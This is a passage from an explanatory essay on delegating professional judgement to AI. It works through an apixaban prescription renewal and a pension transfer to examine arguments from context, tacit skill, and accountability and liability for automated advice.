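# Why professional judgement cannot simply be delegated to a machine: expertise, accountability and automated advice

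## What professional judgement is, and what delegating it to a machine would mean

Professional judgement is the decision that a trained and licensed person makes about someone else's case when no rule fully settles the answer. Doctors exercise it when they prescribe, auditors when they sign an opinion on a company's accounts, and surveyors when they report on the condition of a house. Most countries reserve certain parts of this work for licence holders, who can lose their licence if they do it badly. AI systems have become able to do more of this work since chatbots came into wide use in 2023. Regulators, professional bodies, companies and philosophers disagree about how much of the decision these systems should take over.

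### One request for a blood thinner

A 79-year-old man takes apixaban, an anticoagulant or "blood thinner", and asks his general practice to renew the prescription. His doctor has to gather the facts, frame the problem, draw an inference, choose, explain the choice and sign.

Apixaban is a direct oral anticoagulant, or DOAC. The checklist in NHS South West London's *DOAC Initiation in NVAF and DOAC Monitoring all indications Guidance for HCPs* covers whether the patient takes the tablets, his age and weight, his blood count, his liver and kidney function, and any new medicine that might interact. The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service recommends blood tests and a review appointment every year for a stable patient, and more often for someone who is old, has poor kidney function or has other illnesses.

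The dose depends partly on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how fast the kidneys remove a waste product from the blood. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, warns that this is a different figure from the kidney result that most laboratories report. The prescriber has to calculate it with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which for a man is:

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight (kg) × 1.23 ÷ blood creatinine (µmol/L)

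Suppose that four months ago, at 78, the man weighed 64 kg and had a creatinine of 130, which gave a clearance of 37.5. Now he is 79, weighs 62 kg and has a creatinine of 165, which gives a clearance of 28.2.

How to act on that number depends on why he takes the drug. If he takes apixaban to prevent a stroke caused by an irregular heartbeat, the Specialist Pharmacy Service recommends a reduced dose of 2.5 mg twice a day for a clearance between 15 and 29. If he takes it for a clot in the leg or lung, he should continue, with caution. But if something temporary, such as an operation, provoked the clot, perhaps he should have stopped already, since treatment then usually has a time limit, according to Pulse Today, a magazine for general practitioners. The information needed to choose between these three options may be in a hospital letter from years ago.

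The next step is the inference. His kidneys clear a quarter less than they did in the spring, and he has lost two kilos. The table gives a dose for the new kidney result but not the cause of the change, which might be dehydration, a painkiller he bought at the pharmacy or a disease. Too low a dose risks a preventable stroke and too high a dose risks bleeding, according to GPnotebook. His doctor might issue one month at the lower dose, repeat the blood test and ask him to come in. A colleague might telephone him before issuing anything. Both could defend their decisions, and in this sense no rule fully settles the case. Doctors don't reliably get the easier part right either. Pulse Today reports that several audits found a high rate of wrong doses among patients who take these drugs for an irregular heartbeat.

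The last two steps involve the patient and the law. In *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*, the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers doctors in the UK, expects the doctor to agree the treatment and a review date with the patient, and to explain what to do if he has side effects. The guidance also makes the doctor responsible for the safety of any repeat prescription she proposes or signs. Signing is a reserved act, which the law allows only licensed people to perform. Anyone who performs a reserved act without the licence commits unauthorised practice. The GMC notes that, of the people on its registers, only doctors may sign a prescription, while the others may propose one for an authorised prescriber to review.

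The sequence also occurs outside medicine. The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), analysed professional work as diagnosis, inference and treatment. He distinguished professions from other occupations by their abstract knowledge, which members can apply to problems they have not met before. The economists Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, break the preparation of a tax return into much the same steps as the renewal: gathering and reviewing the client's documents, computing the taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising submission.

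### Which steps an AI system can now take

By late 2026 AI systems could act at each of these steps. Generative AI already helped clinicians to interpret laboratory results, set antibiotic doses and answer patients' questions, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions by itself) with access to the man's record can find the old hospital letter, calculate the clearance, send him questions, and draft both the prescription and the message that explains it. AI has also reached the signing step. In a pilot that Utah opened in October 2026, software chooses an acne treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

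It is harder to say how much of a job this amounts to. Dominski and colleagues split 19,281 work tasks from a US government database into 99,157 subtasks and had language models from three companies rate each one. The models estimated how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish the subtask to a professional standard without a person, and whether people keep an advantage. That advantage could come from physical presence, trust between people, legal or institutional authority, or tacit expert judgement, which is knowledge that practitioners use but cannot fully put into words. A better model may reduce people's advantage in tacit judgement, but an advantage in legal authority lasts until a legislature changes the law. A score that averages these advantages therefore reflects both what AI is able to do and what it is permitted to do.

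The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license doctors in the United States, adopted its policy on AI in April 2024. The policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), describes AI tools as not yet capable of replacing a physician's professional judgement, ethical responsibilities or accountability to the boards. Dominski and colleagues date wide use at work from March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and January 2026 for agents. The FSMB's statement about judgement therefore concerns technology two generations old, but its statement about accountability does not depend on how capable the technology is.

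### Three ways to divide the work

Delegation here means letting a system's output take effect without a qualified person first forming their own view of the case. Whether the renewal involves delegation depends on whether the doctor forms that view before the software's output takes effect.

A clinician may have to approve a prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. The AI drafts a renewal at a lower dose and gives reasons for the change, but nothing happens until she approves it. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a US non-profit that evaluates digital health products, uses blood pressure treatment to set out a scale of autonomy in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026). At the two lowest levels, the software displays readings or recommends a change of dose, and a clinician decides. Most blood pressure products were at these levels in February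 2026. In randomised trials, such tools improved adherence to treatment guidelines and modestly lowered blood pressure.

In another arrangement, the AI decides and a professional checks afterwards. The man gets his tablets today, and the doctor looks through the week's renewals on Friday. At the corresponding level of the PHTI scale, patients get dose changes from software that follows an approved algorithm, and clinicians step in only when a reading crosses a safety threshold. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that drafts legislation for US states, calls this "supervised autonomous AI" and requires that a licensed provider keep the ability to intervene.

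In the remaining arrangement, the AI decides alone. PHTI still called this level hypothetical in February 2026, because no product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) operated without oversight. The ALEC bill defines "fully autonomous AI" as AI that needs no human supervision or intervention "for each distinct case". Under that wording, a system could still count as fully autonomous if a doctor reviewed a sample of its decisions. If she looks at one renewal in ten at the end of the month, the scheme has a check after the fact, but the machine has decided alone for nine patients in ten.

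Any arrangement in which the doctor looks only afterwards is delegation, since the man may have taken the tablets before she opens his record. Approval beforehand avoids delegation only if she really forms a view. A doctor who approves sixty drafts in ten minutes has delegated sixty decisions, even if she signed each one. Qualified human review therefore means examination by a licensed person who has the knowledge, time and authority to reject the output. For the renewal, the doctor must know why the man takes apixaban, have a few minutes to check his kidneys and weight, and be free to refuse. The same problem arises with human colleagues. *Repeat prescribing for GPs*, from Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, advises that a doctor who prescribes on a nurse's recommendation must herself be satisfied that the prescription suits the patient. Software increases the amount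 to review, and participants in the PHTI workshop thought that people could not possibly review every message a chatbot sends. They expected other AI systems to do part of the checking.

### What a licence provides

If no licensed professional makes the decision, the patient loses the protections the licence was meant to secure. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, describe how such licensing usually works. A regulatory body tests a person's education before admitting them to the profession, and often again during their career. Rules of conduct bind the professional at work and sometimes outside it, and can override the wishes of whoever pays. A solicitor in England and Wales, for instance, must put the principles that protect the wider public interest ahead of the client's interests when the two conflict. A professional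 who breaks the rules faces discipline, and in the most serious cases a court can strike them off the register, which ends their right to practise.

Discipline protects future clients but does little for a client who has already been harmed. That client brings a negligence claim, and insurance makes sure there is money to pay it. NiFhaolain and colleagues counted 229 regulated professions in Ireland and found that 69 must carry professional indemnity insurance. All 69 involve risks to people's health, safety or rights. In both disciplinary and negligence cases, professionals have to justify their decisions to the satisfaction of experts in their own field.

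Answerability and liability are different duties. Answerability is the duty and the ability to give reasons for a decision to those it affects, and to accept the consequences. If the man asks why his dose has halved, his doctor owes him an answer, and "the software recommended it" is not enough. Under the FSMB policy, a physician who follows an AI recommendation without a rationale of her own may fall short of the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done, even if the patient does well. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. It can fall on a person, a firm or a product's maker, and in negligence it usually depends on whether that same standard of care was met. Either duty can exist without the other. A software company might compensate the man for his stroke without being able to tell him why the system recommended the dose,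 and a doctor can fully explain a decision that turned out badly and owe no compensation because the decision was reasonable.

According to Medical Protection, the doctor who signs a prescription is legally responsible for it under present English law, whether it is a repeat or a first prescription. The software cannot be the defendant, because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers under the Master of the Rolls, has confirmed this, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's article *AI in healthcare*. How a court would divide the blame between doctor, employer and manufacturer is unclear. In its *Response to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the Professional Standards Authority found almost no case law on the point and judged the existing law unfit for AI.

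### Who regulates whom

The Professional Standards Authority oversees the ten bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England. These bodies license people, as the state medical boards license doctors in the United States. The FSMB says plainly that the boards regulate the physicians who use a tool, not the tool itself. Product regulators oversee the tools. In the United States this is the FDA, and in the UK it is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). If the man's renewal goes wrong, the GMC can discipline the doctor who signed it, and the MHRA can act against the software's maker if the software counts as a medical device.

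AI tools used in healthcare often don't count as medical devices, or they count as devices but face very light requirements. The health technology news site HTN covers both problems in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The MHRA leaves some tools outside the device rules if they only transcribe or summarise consultations, or draft letters for a clinician to review. Many other AI products are on the market because their makers declared them to be Class I, the lowest-risk class, and regulators know little about their risks and benefits. The Commission, which the MHRA set up, reported in September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), its proposals include staged authorisation, modelled on a learner driver's plates, and monitoring for as long as a product is in use.

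Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) note in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the US FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools by 2025, mostly for narrow tasks. According to Penn LDI, the FDA's clearance process is poorly suited to newer systems because it works best when one manufacturer makes a tool for one job, such as classifying growths in the lung. With newer systems, one company may build a general model, a second may adapt it and a third may add functions to it.

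The division of labour assumes that a person acts and a product helps. Software that prescribes without a doctor does a licensed person's work but is still a product, so both kinds of regulator have a claim on it. Health officials in Washington worry that the overlap will slow adoption, according to UA.News' *FDA and CMS seek to avoid gridlock over medical AI*, which summarises a report by STAT News. Medical boards are preparing too, and in May 2026 FSMB (2026) announced a working group on AI tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. In response to a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe without human sign-off, Bressman and colleagues raise the idea of treating the software as a practitioner and giving it its own licence.

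### Four views of who should decide

Some hold that the doctor should decide because she knows things about this man that the machine doesn't, such as how he looked when he last came in. Others hold that someone must answer to him for the decision, however accurate the machine's doses are. A third group would give the work to whatever performs best. They would compare the machine with the care patients receive today, as participants in the PHTI workshop urged, and some patients receive no care at all. Alon Bergman, Ezekiel Emanuel and Robert Wachter lean this way, and Penn LDI reports that they support licensing for clinical AI that carries out tasks without human supervision. The fourth view is that AI may assist while a qualified person stays responsible. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, adopted this view as policy in June 2026. *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026),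 a survey by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that even US states that let AI deliver some of the care still expect a human to be responsible.

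## The argument from context: what experts know about a case that a machine is not told

The view that the doctor should decide because she knows this patient rests on an argument developed mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s, when computer programs generally followed rules that people had written for them. The argument contains three claims, which its supporters often fail to distinguish. The information claim is that the machine lacks facts nobody has given it, such as how frail the patient looked at his last visit. The skill claim is that the machine would not identify his frailty as something worth asking about. The commitment claim is that the machine has nothing at stake if he has a stroke.

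Different evidence would refute each claim. To test the information claim, researchers could give a system the missing facts and compare its advice with the doctor's. To test the skill claim, they could hide the same facts from both and count how many each asks for. The commitment claim is harder to test because it has two versions. A system that does the work as well as careful people would refute the version in which caring matters because it makes people more careful, but no run of good results could refute the version in which caring matters in itself. Information and skill together make up the expertise gap, the difference between what a system and a competent professional bring to a case.

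### A complete file and the wrong advice

In Financial Reporter, a compliance specialist at the insurer BareRock distinguishes a compliant file, which has every document in place, from a suitable one, which shows that the client got the right advice. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial advice in the UK, provides checklists for assessing pension advice. The specialist has seen unsuitable cases pass these checklists and would happily defend some of the cases that failed. These are one practitioner's recollections, and an insurer has its own reasons to want more checking.

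Suppose a woman of 60 asks whether to exchange her employer's pension, which would pay her an income for life, for a lump sum to invest. Her file holds her income and spending, a risk questionnaire, a comparison of the two options and her signature. She wants flexibility and something to leave to her children. She is healthy, has no debts and reports twenty years' experience of investing. Every answer supports the transfer, and the file passes review.

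The twenty years' experience is really her husband's. He has always looked after their investments, and for the past year he has been forgetting to pay the bills. The form covered her health but not his. If she transfers, she may soon have to manage a portfolio alone while caring for him, having given up the one income she did not have to manage.

An AI tool that checked this file would pass it, and so would a human checker who saw nothing else. But in the meeting, the client had said that her husband "used to do all this". One adviser might never have heard the remark, because a colleague ran the meeting. Another might have heard it and not seen that it mattered. A third might have understood it but not followed it up, because the question was awkward and he stood to earn a fee for managing the money. These are separate failures of information, skill and commitment, and the file would look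 the same after any of them.

The BareRock specialist wants firms to use AI to check every file for completeness, and to keep having independent people review cases selected for their risk, at the 10% to 20% share that outside checkers often review already. This would help this client only if the human checker spoke to her or her adviser.

### Facts that nobody recorded

The obvious reply to the information claim is that someone can give the machine the missing information. The adviser can type in a sentence about the husband, or the firm can add a question to the form. The machine can also have more information than the expert. In the apixaban case, software that has processed the man's whole record may have more information about him than a locum doctor who has never met him.

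In a defence of human expertise, *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, Yuan (2026) argues that generative AI is strongest with knowledge that someone has already written down, while experts also sense weak signals, such as emerging tension or a loss of trust, before any formal indicator changes. Documents and task logs often miss these signals. Yuan proposes building systems that capture them over time and have experts confirm what they mean, but does not test the idea. If such systems worked, they could narrow the gap between what experts know about a case and what a machine is told.

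How much they could narrow it depends on what a recording preserves. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, recounts in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when he saw photographs of a man called Gold, his suspected accomplice. Fuchs recognised Gold only from a film of him walking about. Polanyi was interested in the skill of recognition, but the film also contained information that the photographs left out.

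The same ambiguity affects a case that the BareRock specialist had heard about. A client half-joked that he would rather go to Dignitas, the Swiss assisted-dying organisation, than into care. The adviser understood at once, but the AI meeting notes flagged suicidal thoughts. If the tool worked from a transcript, it had no record of his tone of voice, and better input might have prevented the mistake. If it had the sound recording, it was unable to recognise the joke.

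Some facts will stay out of a machine's reach for good reasons. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes software that learns by observing a professional at work, and treats consent and confidentiality as conditions to settle before observation begins. A client may also confide in someone she trusts and not want what she said on file. One such fact can be decisive, as in the psychologist Paul Meehl's case of a broken leg that overturns a formula's prediction. The claim that the professional has information the machine lacks therefore holds in particular cases, but it gives no general reason to think that the professional is better informed than the machine.

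### Knowing what to ask

Someone has to notice that a fact is missing before anyone can supply it. Donald Schön (1983) called this part of professional work problem setting. People decide what to attend to, and in what context, before they start problem solving, which is choosing the best means to an agreed end. For example, before engineers can ask how best to build a road, somebody has to choose which road to build, in a situation that mixes geography, money and politics. If the road then destroys a neighbourhood, the engineers face a problem that was not in their calculations.

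The pension decision can be framed as a question about which option will probably leave more money, or about who will manage the money in ten years' time. The husband's memory is relevant only to the second question. Schön held that choosing between such frames is not a technical problem, because a technique can only be applied once the problem has been framed. He thought that professionals could rely on research-based technique on the "high, hard ground" of practice, but that the problems people care about most lie in a "swampy lowland" where ends conflict and cases don't match the textbook.

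Polanyi's work gives a reason to doubt that a longer checklist would be enough. A cyclist attends to the riding and keeps her balance through many small movements that she couldn't list. If she concentrated on each movement, she would probably fall off. Polanyi thought diagnosis works the same way. A textbook gives medical students the symptoms of a disease, but he considered this knowledge useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside. He accepted that an observer can identify some parts of a skill, but learning the parts doesn't teach anyone to coordinate them.

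The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described how people acquire this kind of knowledge. In research that the US Air Force funded, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, argued that learners begin with abstract rules and come to depend on concrete experience. Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, gives a later version of the stages, with driving as one example:

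- A novice changes gear at the speed the instructor has named.
- An advanced beginner also listens to the engine.
- A competent driver notices more than she can handle, so she chooses a plan that tells her what to ignore.
- A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a bend too fast, but still has to decide what to do about it.
- An expert's foot simply lifts off the accelerator.

On this account, an expert adviser recognises that "used to" is the important part of the sentence without following a rule. A program that applies rules to a list of features would remain at a novice's level however many rules it had.

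The brothers' evidence was mostly descriptive and came from training manuals, from interviews with pilots and from learners' reports of how their perception changed. They distrusted laboratory tasks because these remove the context in which people use their skill. They did run one experiment, in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The games suggest that a strong player can manage with very little conscious analysis, but not that a machine has to play in the same way. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s.

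Most current AI systems also avoid the original attack, because they learn from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. Polanyi's argument is open to the same reply. He showed that a teacher can't put a whole skill into words and that the pupil has to work out the rest by intelligent effort, but a model that learns from examples doesn't need the words either. Some experiments he cited resemble machine training. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones it followed.

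Dreyfus and Dreyfus took up this reply themselves in a 1988 essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. They accepted that neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simple units, don't depend on a theory of the task. But they raised a new doubt about generalisation, because any set of examples fits more than one pattern. Suppose a system studies a thousand renewals in which a doctor cut the dose. In every one, the patient's kidneys had got worse and the doctor hadn't seen him for months. The system could learn to react to the kidneys or to the long absence, and the difference would show only when a patient arrived whose kidneys were worse but whom the doctor had seen the day before. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought a network could learn from its own experience as people do only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body.

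That condition now looks too strong. Language models have no bodies, yet they usually generalise in ways that people find sensible. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) suggests that this is because the models start from human writing, which already divides the world into the things people find worth naming. She remains sceptical, because she thinks AI still can't reliably handle whatever falls outside its training.

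Weber and Taneja acknowledge that the problem of too many patterns remains in a weaker form, because many different methods would fit any finite set of observations. A system can therefore match an expert's past decisions and still have learned the wrong method. Their software drafts work for a professional to correct. It gains autonomy at a task only when corrections become rarer and a person approves the change. In their small pilot, average quality on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the software had a structured account of the professional's method, but another language model awarded the scores, and both authors work for the company that developed the software.

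Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that tacit judgement can pass to a machine. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, they asked experts to explain their verdicts on particular AI answers about the news, and turned the explanations into written standards for an automated judge. They scored the judge with F1, which falls when the judge flags the wrong items or misses the right ones, and reaches 1 for a perfect match with the experts' consensus. The judge scored 0.81 and 0.97 on source quality and 0.86 on political and editorial neutrality. Leading models without the standards did much worse on source quality. All the authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which is building such judges. Even so, the result suggests that experts can put a good deal of their tacit knowledge into words when asked about specific cases.

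But the judge had each answer in front of it, and nobody asked it to notice what a client had failed to mention. Medical comparisons can have the same limit. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, cites a study in which AI matched panels of specialists on aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, and other work in which physicians typically did better on ambiguous cases of uncommon conditions. If researchers supply the facts of the case, such studies leave out the step that Schön thought came first. The broad claim that a machine can't acquire tacit skill at all does not hold, but a doubt about that first step remains, and an audit of legal chatbots has begun to test it.

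### Whether the adviser has to care

In Stuart Dreyfus's account, caring is part of how people learn. From the competent stage onward, no rule covers every situation, so the learner has to choose a plan and feels responsible for the result. He cites Patricia Benner's study of student nurses, in which those who stayed emotionally detached stopped improving. He also repeats the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that chess machines are good at attaining their goal but "do not give a damn" about winning. The nursing study may well support the claim about people, but chess machines became excellent without caring, which counts against extending it to every learner.

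In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher of computing Brian Cantwell Smith separated reckoning, the calculating power at which computers excel, from judgement. Mitchell quotes his definition of judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith counted both rule-based programs and deep learning as reckoning, so his argument also covers modern systems that learn from examples. Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains that these systems have no "skin in the game". For Smith, a system must be able to tell appearance from reality, and the difference must also matter to it. Mitchell agrees, and argues that although chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires, they have no self for which anything is at stake.

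The woman with the pension might wonder why this should concern her, since she would be better off with software that always requested details about her husband than with an adviser who cared but forgot to ask. Smith's supporters could answer that caring matters once the form is full, because someone who cares whether the description is true has a reason to keep looking, while a system that only has to complete the description can stop. Researchers could test this prediction about behaviour by checking which systems keep requesting information when nothing in the file prompts them to. Developers could also train a system to look for facts that would overturn its advice. If the training worked, there would be little left for this version of the commitment claim to explain.

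Joseph Weizenbaum objected to delegating judgement to machines regardless of how they behaved. He was the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in conversation. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, his 1976 book separates deciding, which a computer can do, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on emotion as well as calculation. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, he grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even reach correct ones. He still thought nobody should give them such tasks, because they would always decide on bases "no human being should be willing to accept". He opposed psychotherapy by machine even if it cured people.

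Better accuracy therefore can't refute Weizenbaum's argument. His opponents have to dispute his moral premise that people lose something when they put a human problem to an intelligence "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*). Many patients would probably feel no such loss over a repeat prescription, but more might feel it over a decision to stop treatment.

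The premise also assumes that the professional is paying attention, and a doctor who approves sixty drafts in ten minutes is not. Closeness to the client does not always help either. The BareRock specialist reports that in-house reviewers lose objectivity because they sit beside the advisers and know the clients, and once had outside firms check the same cases blind to counter this. The commitment claim therefore provides only a moral reason to want a person for some decisions, to be weighed against the quality of the advice.

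### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

The argument from context also assumes that the expert's sense of the case is usually right. Aiersilan compares AI's confident errors with familiar human ones, such as anchoring on a first impression or settling on a diagnosis too early. Experience alone doesn't remove these human errors.

Psychologists have studied when expert judgement helps, and Goldfarb and colleagues summarise the main results. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is valid only when the environment has patterns regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. James Shanteau had similarly concluded in 1992 that experts do best when they can break a problem into parts, check their answers against a standard and get regular feedback. Philip Tetlock found that expertise tends to fail where these conditions are not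 met, as in long-range political forecasting. In his later work, forecasters who used structured methods and regularly checked their calibration did much better.

These conditions expose a weakness in the Dreyfus brothers' examples. Driving, chess, flying and speaking a foreign language all give quick feedback in a fairly regular setting. A driver who brakes too late finds out within seconds. A pension adviser may have retired before anyone knows whether a transfer was a mistake, and by then the markets and the client's family will have changed in ways no earlier case could have taught him to expect. An auditor who signs a bad opinion on a company that happens to survive may never learn of the error.

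Goldfarb and colleagues think that important tasks in diagnosis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment may meet the conditions. That seems true of some tasks but not others within the same job. If the doctor suspects that dehydration has affected the man's kidneys, she can repeat the blood test and find out within days whether they have recovered. But if she lowers his apixaban dose and he has no bleed, she can't tell whether the lower dose prevented one.

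A professional who follows a hunch about what to ask a client usually gets an answer on the spot, so she has many chances to learn which hunches are good. But a hunch about what to choose may go uncorrected for a whole career. The argument from context is therefore a stronger reason to have a professional question the client than to trust her intuition about the final choice.

A machine that learns from experts' past choices has the same problem, because it copies decisions that nobody has checked against results. Unlike an individual, a firm or a health service can follow thousands of clients for years, record which advice turned out badly, and use the results to correct both its professionals and its software.

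## The argument from accountability: why someone must answer for advice

Suppose doctors chose the wrong dose of apixaban for three patients in a hundred, and an AI system for only one. The argument from context would lose most of its force, because the doctors would be making more errors despite knowing their patients. But a patient harmed by the system's error would still want to know why he got that dose, whether anyone was at fault and who would pay for his care. The argument from accountability rests on the need to answer these questions, which remains even if greater accuracy means they arise less often.

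### Why a client needs someone to rely on

Clients usually can't check expert advice. The man with the apixaban prescription doesn't know whether 2.5 mg is right, and he may not find out from the result. He relies on his doctor, which is reasonable because she owes him duties and her regulator can end her career if she neglects them. An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't owe him duties. Its developer can withdraw it after a mistake, which protects later patients, but the software has no career to lose. A person must therefore answer for the advice.

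Parts of this reasoning depend on facts that could change. A client can already put the same question to several AI systems and compare the answers, but if they conflict, he needs someone to tell him which to believe. A legislature could also give AI systems legal personality, with duties and money of their own. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats such questions as practical. On that view, whether a system truly has goals matters less than whether it is useful to deal with it as if it did.

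The argument shows that somebody must answer for the advice, but the last step, that this should be a licensed individual, also needs further justification. A company is already a legal person, which owes duties and can pay damages and fines.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody deserves the blame for what some machines do. In his view, people are responsible for what happens only if they know the relevant facts and can choose how to act on them. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the instructions how it will behave, so she answers for what she does with it, and the manufacturer answers if it behaves differently. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. But a machine that learns during use changes its own rules, and eventually neither its maker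 nor its operator can predict what it will do.

One of Matthias's examples was a program that checks biopsy images for lung cancer when no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make it very unlikely to miss a cancer. Suppose it tells a healthy woman that she has cancer. The programmer did the best he could, and the clinic had nobody who could have spotted the mistake. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one can fairly be blamed because nobody controlled or could foresee what the system did. He saw no way to avoid such gaps except to give up learning machines, which he thought unrealistic.

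His argument is weaker for a model that its developer trains, tests and then leaves unchanged. The developer of the imaginary dosing system knows that it will give about one patient in a hundred the wrong dose, though not which patients. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that some legal scholars think courts can work with foresight this general. Yao accepts that such foresight can help establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide fault among several parties.

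In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that computing spreads the work on a product, and so the blame for it, among many people. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave several cancer patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. No single person had caused the harm. A wrong dose of apixaban could have as many sources, including the company that trained the model, the one that built the dosing tool, the hospital that bought it and the doctor who signed the prescription. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the more complex the system, the harder it is to reconstruct what went wrong.

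The problem of many hands and the responsibility gap need different remedies. When several people each have some control, as in the problem of many hands, the law can name one of them in advance as responsible for making sure the whole system works. In a responsibility gap, nobody has enough control, so naming someone only means blaming her for what she could not have prevented.

Philosophers disagree about whether the responsibility gap exists. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists such as Matthias, who think nothing can close it, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates one. Kiener (2025) argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and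 the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps occur and welcomes some of them. When every option sacrifices something important, as when a hospital has one bed and two patients who need it, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a person a heavy burden.

Kiener's description fits the dosing tool, since people built it, bought it and used it. But people can contribute to a harm without doing wrong. If everyone took reasonable care and the tool was the best available, the patient who got the wrong dose has suffered an accident. Medicine had such accidents before AI, and Matthias himself noted that society spreads their cost through taxes and insurance. Whether that is enough depends on what a harmed patient is owed besides money.

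### What a company could provide without a professional

Matthias mostly treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, but later writers have separated them. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, lists four gaps that others have distinguished, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The harmed patient's demands are simpler: compensation, somebody to blame if there was fault, and an answer.

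A company can pay compensation, often more than an individual could. If it has promised to pay for any harm its system does, nobody has to be at fault. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that a Canadian court held an airline liable for false statements by its chatbot. No licensed professional had vouched for those statements.

It is harder for a company to answer. It can keep detailed records, and *AUDITA* proposes a way to trace from such records which agent's conduct caused a bad outcome. The man could then learn how the system arrived at 5 mg, but not whether 5 mg was a defensible dose for someone of his age with his kidneys. For that, the company would need an employee who understood the medicine and could look at his case. She could do this after he complained, even if she hadn't made the decision. Answerability therefore requires that a client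 can reach a qualified person with the authority to admit a mistake, but it doesn't by itself require that person to approve every prescription beforehand.

Companies can deserve blame, for example if they skip tests or give a doctor ten minutes to approve sixty drafts. *The Accountability Horizon* cites research by Noh suggesting that the public is willing to distribute responsibility across people and AI systems. But a fine falls on a company's shareholders, while a careless doctor may lose the right to practise. This threat also works before anyone is harmed. If a doctor's employer tells her to approve prescriptions she considers unsafe, she has a strong personal reason to refuse and can cite her obligation to her regulator. An employee without a licence has less protection. This independence from the employer is the best reason to make an individual professional answerable as well as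 a company.

### One wrong dose and who pays for it

Suppose the man attends an NHS hospital clinic in England. An AI dosing tool uses the kidney function figure from the laboratory report instead of calculating his creatinine clearance, and recommends that he stay on 5 mg of apixaban twice a day when he should now take 2.5 mg. A doctor at the clinic signs off the dose. Three weeks later he has a bleed in the brain.

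There is almost no case law on harm caused by AI, so the fullest guide is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. It doesn't bind judges, although they have adopted earlier Taskforce statements. It concludes that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special regime for AI, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports.

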